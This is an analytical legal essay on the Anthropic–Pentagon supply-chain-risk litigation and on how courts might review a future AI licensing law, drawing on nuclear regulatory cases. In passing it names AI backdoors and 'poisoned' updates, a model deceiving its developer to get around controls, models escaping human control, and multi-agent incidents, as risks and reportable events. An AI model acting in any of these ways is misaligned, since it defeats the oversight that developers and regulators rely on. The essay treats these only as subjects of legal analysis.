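Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout this time, the terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself would choose and attack targets.

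In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing surveillance law did not foresee what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. (The first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.)

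Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Hegseth used two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
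|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Findings the official must make in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
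| Main safeguard | A report to Congress on the milder measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which may come afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Result in court | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

The Pentagon based both designations mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He argued that the risk grew as the company insisted on its terms, criticised the Pentagon in the press, and questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad.

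### The California ruling: a "slim" record

The evidence contradicted much of the memorandum. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that a model does not change once it is running on military systems. The company cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. To change anything, it must train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in future versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. They argued instead that the company could not be trusted and might secretly "poison" an update.

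Lin held that this did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote the law in response to fears of hostile code hidden in military systems, and she read it as covering secret acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She found no "articulable" reason to expect sabotage.

An open refusal could make tampering either more or less likely. A supplier that planned to tamper with its product would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. But a company with strong moral views might be more willing than others to act on them in secret. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 would tamper. If half the honest suppliers but only a tenth of the tamperers would openly refuse such a contract, a refusal lowers the chance of tampering to about 1 in 5,000. If the proportions are reversed, a refusal raises it to about 1 in 200. The Pentagon assumed something like the second case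 and never explained why.

The department also failed to follow the required procedure. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any milder measure, and his six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the explanation that the statute requires. The Pentagon's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who is responsible for research and engineering, wrote it instead. He said that his office had taken over such work because of its expertise in AI, but nobody had amended the regulation.

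Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, largely because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, but Michael dated his analysis the following Monday. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government was soon discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive fields. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

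This led to Lin's constitutional ruling. When a person shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for an official penalty, the government must prove that it would have imposed the penalty anyway, and Lin held that the government had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a concern about its supply chain, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's statements to the press. The penalties were also much wider than the supposed danger, since they reached agencies with no military role. Lin found that eight civilian agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had unlawfully cut off Anthropic on the president's order. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with the company.

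Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything. It remained free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit: "what Anthropic does, not why"

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so he did not need to show that the company could interfere with a running model. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute about the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

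Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the risk need not involve a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Katsas answered the point about unchangeable models by noting that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber" and so will need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training.

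Both courts described the technology correctly. Lin considered whether Anthropic could sabotage a model that the Pentagon had already tested and installed, while Katsas considered whether the company decides what the next model will do. But on Katsas's reading, the definition of "supply chain risk" hardly distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors. Any developer that trains a model to refuse to help make a chemical weapon, for example, has denied a function to its users. If all such developers create a supply chain risk, the choice of which to exclude depends on the other findings, which are that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work.

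The majority did not examine those findings very closely. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and cost of a detailed inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. In *Limerick* and the 2012 fuel-storage case, judges sent decisions back because the NRC had skipped an inquiry the law required.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must refer to deliberate, deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on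 Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Henderson's reading seems better. The majority's version makes the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" almost redundant, because any act they describe would also count as manipulation. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The best argument for Katsas's reading is that Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law and chose the broader "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018.

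### What the difference in wording does not explain

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both rulings could in principle be right. But the courts also disagreed on matters that do not depend on the word "manipulate".

Katsas and Lin disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas held that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. But the government had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so she inferred that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion. These accounts are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the president's order and the ban on contractors' private dealings, which look much more like punishment than a decision about one department's suppliers.

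Lin and the majority also disagreed about notice. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have cleared up Michael's central mistake about how Claude works. The majority thought the Pentagon could act before giving notice because the matter was urgent. It added that any error was harmless, since Anthropic had later sent its objections and Hegseth had rejected them on 3 June. That reasoning gives an agency little incentive to hear objections before it has committed itself in public.

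The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas took the question about the overseas operation as evidence that Claude might not be dependable. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

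### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's evidence is a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

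The government had appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August decision too. The designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

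### National security, procurement or expertise?

The government asked for something like super deference. Its lawyers told Lin that predictions about supply-chain risk fall within the Pentagon's "area of special expertise", so her review must be "most deferential". This wording is very close to Justice O'Connor's in *Baltimore Gas*, but it leaves out her reference to the frontiers of science. Lin replied that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", and she cited no nuclear case. Katsas did not mention frontier science when he summarised his reasons, and his main argument did not depend on it, because he was interpreting a statute and relying on facts that Anthropic admitted.

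The D.C. Circuit deferred mostly on national security and military procurement. In April all three judges refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. In September the majority likewise treated balancing a new technology's risks as the secretary's job. Scientific uncertainty played some part. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability, together with the loss of trust, might be enough to justify the designation.

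If deference should follow expertise, the Pentagon deserved a good deal of it on what happens when software refuses an order in combat, which its officers understand far better than a judge does. It deserved very little on whether Anthropic could interfere with a running model, because its officers had no such advantage there and were wrong. The Harvard programme proposes testing whether an agency actually consulted its experts, which would also count against a risk assessment written by the chief negotiator. Pretext makes the problem worse, because an explanation written after the decision reveals little about what the experts believed.

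The government replies that judges should not manage military suppliers. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. This would be a strong objection to an order that made the Pentagon keep using Claude, but neither court considered issuing one. The objection has some force for subcontractors, whose products may have Claude built in. Lin pointed out that this concern was absent from Michael's memorandum and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracting. But the rule she cited covers companies that have been debarred, suspended or otherwise excluded, so it does not fully address the concern.

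### How far the case resembles reactor regulation

As in the nuclear cases, judges with no technical training had to review an official's prediction about a rare event inside a system that even its makers do not fully understand. Readers of Michael's four pages had to take an official's word, as they did with Frank Pittman's testimony on nuclear waste. Lin's ruling fits the pattern of agencies losing when they have not examined the particular danger they rely on. The D.C. Circuit's ruling looks more like *Metropolitan Edison*, where the court's reading of a statute made the quality of the analysis largely irrelevant.

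Events since the designations are weak evidence of who was right. Lin observed that the government had identified no harm in the five months after she first blocked the section 3252 designation. But the other designation was in force throughout those months, so the Pentagon still had some protection.

The Pentagon, unlike the NRC in the reactor cases, was a customer in a dispute with its supplier. The NRC licenses plants that other people own and has no contract with the owners at stake. The Anthropic case also raises constitutional claims, which the reactor cases did not, and even Adler, who defends super deference, would not extend it to those claims. The statutes at issue concern sabotage and set no standard for how safe an AI system must be.

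The case also differed from the nuclear cases, in which opponents of reactors usually complained that a regulator had been too relaxed about a hazard. Here the Pentagon objected that a company had been too cautious. Amodei's own safety claim was that Claude could not yet be trusted to kill without human supervision, and neither court had to decide whether he was right.

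## What the nuclear cases imply for courts reviewing AI risk

The Pentagon dealt with Anthropic as a customer, and no statute yet makes a federal agency license AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Courts deferred to the NRC partly because it knew a lot about reactors, but also because Congress had given it the decision and it had to keep a record and publish reasons that a judge could check. A company that decides its own model is safe enough to release has no such claim to deference, because Congress has delegated nothing to it and the APA does not cover private firms. If the model injures someone, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care, and it owes no deference to the company's opinion that it did.

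Federal officials have some informal influence. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House group has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and the administration's current approach already amounts to approval before release. Courts would have little reason to defer to such an approval, because no statute sets out what the officials must decide. If the developer cooperates, a court may have no order to review.

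### Three bills before Congress

OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023, but the federal government later began opposing state rules on them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. By December 2026 Congress had three substantial proposals before it. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop a dangerous model, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

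Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to reactor licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government testers inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. A court hearing such a liability suit would not have to defer to anyone's prediction of harm, because the harm would already have happened.

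Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because its current version sets no binding federal safety standards. It began as a joint bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined the revision. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the original, which went to committee on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the original, called it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", referring to an emergency power. The original bill set out in detail how courts would review that power.

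In the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. As with "adequate protection" for reactors, the definition has no probability attached. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and would have to give the facts and main reasons in writing. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would also need a technical assessment that applied them. (A Secretary who never publishes a method never has to write the assessment.)

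The Secretary could also act before making the finding, by issuing a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Only the federal trial court in Washington could review it, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The judge would apply the APA's ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test.

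Under these time limits, many orders would end before a court ruled on them. A provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days, but the two Anthropic rulings came 177 and 206 days after the formal designations. Under the July text, judges had to move as fast as possible and could suspend a final order in the meantime, as Judge Lin did in March through a preliminary order. But no court could suspend a provisional order, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. This exception would probably not help a company that accused the government of punishing it for its speech.

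The emergency provisions also treat the two sides of a dispute very differently.

| | Developer whose model the Secretary blocks | Resident who wants the Secretary to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A decision within 30 days of asking | None |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary | Not applicable, because there is no hearing |
| Access to evidence | Everything the Secretary relied on | Published orders and audit reports, with redactions |
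| Court | Yes, once the order is final | Probably not, if the Secretary declines to act |

The last entry follows from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A licensing law would give residents more recourse, because an approval can be challenged in court. If the law doesn't address judicial review, the APA sets the standard and lets people harmed by the decision sue, provided they have standing.

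### Residents challenge an approval

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring licenses for AI models, and the regulator approves a model after finding its catastrophic risk negligible. People who live beside a chemical plant sue because they fear that someone will use the model to attack the plant. No court has decided such a case, so any view of how a court would probably rule is an inference from the nuclear rulings.

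The residents might lose on standing before any judge considered the model. In *Beyond Nuclear*, living within ten miles of a reactor was enough for standing, but a model's danger isn't concentrated around one site. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, everyone nearby is exposed to that whole risk. If a model has the same chance of causing one deadly attack, but 10,000 chemical works are equally likely targets, the chance for any one town is 1 in a billion. The danger to the country may be just as great, but each person who might sue has a much weaker claim to a personal injury. The residents would have a stronger claim if their plant was an unusually attractive target.

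If the residents get past that, they might ask for a hearing to cross-examine the developer's engineers. Under *Vermont Yankee*, a judge could not order one unless the statute required it. They might be worse off than the reactor opponents of 1973, who at least had a public hearing on a general rule. Approving one model is an adjudication, for which the APA requires very little procedure unless another statute calls for a formal hearing.

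They would also have trouble attacking the prediction itself. *Baltimore Gas* would help a regulator that had explained how an attack might happen, estimated its likelihood and harm, and disclosed its doubts. But a run of clean tests would not by itself justify the word "negligible". Suppose evaluators ask the model for dangerous help a million times and it always refuses. By a standard statistical rule, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in a million. If users make 100,000 such requests a day, the model could still comply about twice a week. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. The sponsors of the July bill apparently thought it might not, since the incidents developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A judge can ask how the regulator got from the tests to its conclusion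 even without doing the statistics.

Some residents may be ill from worry. Under *Metropolitan Edison*, the regulator could leave this out of its NEPA review, and NEPA might not cover the attack either. Approving software changes the physical environment mainly through the power and water that data centres use, and chemicals would escape only if a criminal acted first. The Third Circuit found a similar link too weak at Oyster Creek, while the Ninth Circuit required a study at Diablo Canyon. An AI statute could define harm more broadly than NEPA does. The July bill, however, counted only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident, so it would exclude harm that built up through many small ones.

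The residents' best argument would be that the regulator left something out, for example by testing the model alone and never studying what many copies might do together. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations pointed to a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026). If the residents sent the regulator evidence of such incidents and got no answer, *Limerick* and the 2012 fuel-storage ruling would support them. But *Seven County* would support the regulator, because it lets an agency decide how broad its NEPA review should be.

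A list in the statute could settle much of this. The July bill named three routes to catastrophe: a model helping someone make weapons, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping human control. A regulator that ignored one of these altogether would overlook something Congress told it to consider, which *State Farm* forbids. Courts would give more leeway to a regulator that studied escape but not escape by groups of models.

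The regulator might answer that the developer has promised to monitor users and block dangerous requests. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit refused to accept the NRC's inspections as proof that fuel pools would not leak, but in 2026 it accepted maintenance rules as support for a larger analysis. The approval would therefore be more likely to survive in court if independent testers had tried to defeat the safeguards and reported the results. ARI and its allies complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into whether companies keep their commitments. If the regulator also lacks that insight, its position resembles the NRC's in 2012.

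Finally, suppose that a panel of outside scientists had advised against approval. The EPA lost the Yucca Mountain case because Congress had required its rule to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice. The July bill also provided for expert panels, but only to "advise" on which private auditors to license. Under wording like that, a panel's advice could be rejected as long as the regulator gave a sensible reason.

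### The developer challenges a refusal

If the regulator instead refused to approve the same model and the developer sued, the court would again ask whether the regulator had examined the evidence and explained its decision. A regulator that had done both would probably win again.

The same evidence can support either approving an AI model or refusing it. Suppose the studies support any yearly probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for an incident that would kill 100,000 people. The expected deaths are then between 0.1 and 100 a year. If medical uses of the model would save 10 lives a year, a regulator that prefers the low estimate can approve the model and one that prefers the high estimate can refuse it. A deferential court would uphold either decision. The Supreme Court approved of leeway for cautious assumptions in *Benzene* and gave leeway for an optimistic one in *Baltimore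 Gas*.

People who want strict AI regulation therefore have no general reason to favour deference, and neither do people who want little, because deference helps each side only when it agrees with whoever runs the agency. Under the July bill, that would have been the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at will. The Secretary would have had to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could have overruled them. A court that deferred to the Secretary's decision would be deferring more to the president's authority than to expertise.

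A developer's lawsuit against a refusal and residents' lawsuit against an approval would still not be equally hard. A developer always has standing, knows more about the model than the government does, and can afford good lawyers. It may also have constitutional claims, as Anthropic did. But a refusal usually stays in force during the lawsuit. If the developer wins, it has lost time and money but can still release the model. If residents win after the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), cancelling the approval will not get back the copies people have already downloaded. A court could protect the residents only by suspending the approval at the start of the lawsuit, when it knows least about the case.

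### How far AI resembles a reactor

AI and nuclear power are most comparable in their worst outcomes. Nobody can measure the odds of either kind of disaster by experiment, so officials must rely on expert judgment about events that could kill many people, and somebody has to decide before the evidence is complete. The argument that Congress, not a court, should choose who makes that decision is as strong for AI as it was for buried nuclear waste.

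Reactor engineers have an agreed method for estimating a plant's failure rate from those of its parts. Their estimates have sometimes been badly wrong, but critics can find the weak step, as they did with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for estimating the chance that an AI model will help design a weapon or evade its developer's control. Garcia could rely on a margin of 120 in *Beyond Nuclear* because the NRC had two sets of figures to compare. An AI regulator that claimed a wide margin of safety would find it harder to identify the figures behind it.

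Experts also disagree more about AI risk than they did about nuclear risk. ARI and its allies describe the risks as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential", while others in the field think these fears are exaggerated. If one competent group puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, a court that defers to the regulator's expertise is deferring to the regulator's choice of experts. The German courts' rule that regulators must consider respectable minority opinion would help here. American judges come close to this rule when they ask why an agency never answered a serious study.

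AI is easier for regulators to assess than nuclear power in one respect, because evaluators can run a model millions of times, whereas engineers cannot melt down reactors as a routine test. Evaluators can directly measure small failures, such as how often a model agrees to help with an attack. Most of the uncertainty is about how a small failure would lead to a disaster.

AI companies also hold the evidence first, whereas the AEC wrote its own survey of nuclear waste, though a poor one. Under the July bill, the largest developers would have hired private auditors licensed by the government. The regulator could have read the full reports, but developers could have withheld parts of the public version to protect trade secrets or safeguards, and the government's copies would have been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Auditors would have been immune from almost all lawsuits over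 a catastrophe, unless a seriously injured person could prove wilful misconduct. Under these conditions, a judge may be the first outsider to read the regulator's full reasoning, and has no critic's response to compare it with.

AI also changes faster than courts work. The decision in *Baltimore Gas* came eleven years after the AEC proposed its waste rule, and the decision upholding the NRC's 2024 accident study came almost two years after the study. Salt beds changed little in that time, but a two-year-old AI approval may concern a model that hardly anyone still uses. American judges also generally consider only what the agency knew when it decided. Courts could therefore be most useful in reviewing the general rules and methods that a regulator applies to one model after another.

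Most of the nuclear opponents' victories came under NEPA. NEPA may not cover most harm from AI, so people who challenge an approval may have no such claim unless Congress writes a similar duty to study dangers into the new law.

### Forecasts that can be checked sooner

The nuclear agencies' forecasts took decades to fail, but an AI regulator could learn much sooner how accurate its forecasts are. If it predicts that no model will be able to do a certain task within a year, anyone can check the prediction a year later, and a court could look at how such predictions had turned out.

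That record would matter most if a regulator approved a model for several years because it expected that users would not be able to make it do something dangerous in that time. If the regulator's earlier forecasts had mostly underestimated what models could do, a judge could fairly ask whether it had allowed for that. A regulator that ignored those errors would arguably have failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

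A poor record of forecasting capabilities would not show that the regulator also underestimates the chance of catastrophe. A model can become much better at mathematics without becoming more likely to harm anyone, and better models may also help defend against attacks. The forecasting errors would also be correlated, because a single unexpected burst of progress would make almost every forecast from the period too low. Hundreds of failed predictions may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

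### *Loper Bright* and an AI regulator

Lawyers can argue either way about how much the end of *Chevron* deference would hamper a new AI agency. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, listed the rules that will constrain AI among the important questions that judges would now control. Congress cannot foresee what models will do in five years, so any statute will have gaps, and Kagan thinks courts are the wrong body to fill them. There are also reasons to be less concerned. William Schultz expects courts to keep deferring to the science in agency decisions, and the majority indicated that Congress can leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable".

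The July text has examples of both. The regulator was to update its rules "as the Under Secretary determines to be necessary or appropriate", which leaves considerable discretion. But the emergency power required an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any catastrophic risk that exists today, even if the catastrophe could not happen for years. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would choose between these readings, and might do so before considering any evidence about the model. The Anthropic litigation depended on a similar dispute over the word "manipulate".

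Kagan's concern therefore applies mainly to laws that rely on definitions. If Congress explicitly lets the regulator decide which risks are unacceptable, *Loper Bright* should matter less. But a future regulator could use the same freedom to weaken the rules.

### Writing the lessons into a statute

The cases suggest several provisions Congress could include in an AI law. Except where an author is named, these are inferences from the rulings, not published proposals.

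The most useful provision in a statute would probably be a list of findings that the regulator must make before it approves or blocks a model. In 2012 the NRC lost because it had estimated how likely a fire in a spent-fuel pool was but not how much harm one would do. A statute could require both estimates for each named route to catastrophe, and allow them to be given in words where numbers would be falsely precise. Judges would then have something definite to check without needing engineering expertise. But each required finding would also be another ground for a lawsuit, and officials may neglect dangers that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the list.

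Congress could also require the regulator to publish what it does not know. Judge Wilkey thought that an agency earned more latitude by disclosing its assumptions, and the cases broadly support him. Yellin's comparison of the benzene and waste rulings suggests that officials may fear disclosure will count against them in court, so the law could add that an admission of doubt alone is not grounds for overturning a decision. Some doubts would be dangerous to publish, because attackers could learn from them which safeguards are weak. Judges could read those parts in private, but then nobody outside the government and the company could answer them, which was Bazelon's complaint about Pittman's testimony.

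A law naming outside advisers, like the one Congress passed for Yucca Mountain, would give judges a published opinion to compare with the agency's decision. The Harvard programme's questions about an agency's own experts are a weaker substitute, but they need no new law. The advisers' power would depend on the law's wording. If decisions must be "consistent with" their advice, whoever appoints them largely controls the outcome. Many people who understand frontier models also work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. The advice can also become outdated. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit held the EPA to a 1995 report, which made sense for rock that had been stable for millions of years. Advisers on AI would need to report at least every year.

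Fixed review dates would deal with forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The NRC had little reason to hurry after the 1979 ruling, because the ruling didn't stop anything while the agency worked. An AI approval could expire unless the regulator renewed it on current evidence, much as the July bill would have ended a ban after 90 days. This would favour caution, since a late decision would in effect withdraw a product that people relied on. However, a short-staffed regulator might renew approvals without much thought.

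A review date is also of little use if the regulator cannot act on what it finds. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and required the regulator to reconsider that threshold at least every two years, but allowed it only to raise the figure. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the regulator would have had to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

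Congress would also have to decide who may take part. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the challengers lost because they had never become parties to the licensing case. An AI law could make anyone who files a substantial comment a party, so outsiders could challenge an approval as readily as a developer can challenge a refusal. They would still need standing, which Congress cannot grant to people with no real injury. Some challengers would be rival companies trying to delay a competitor.
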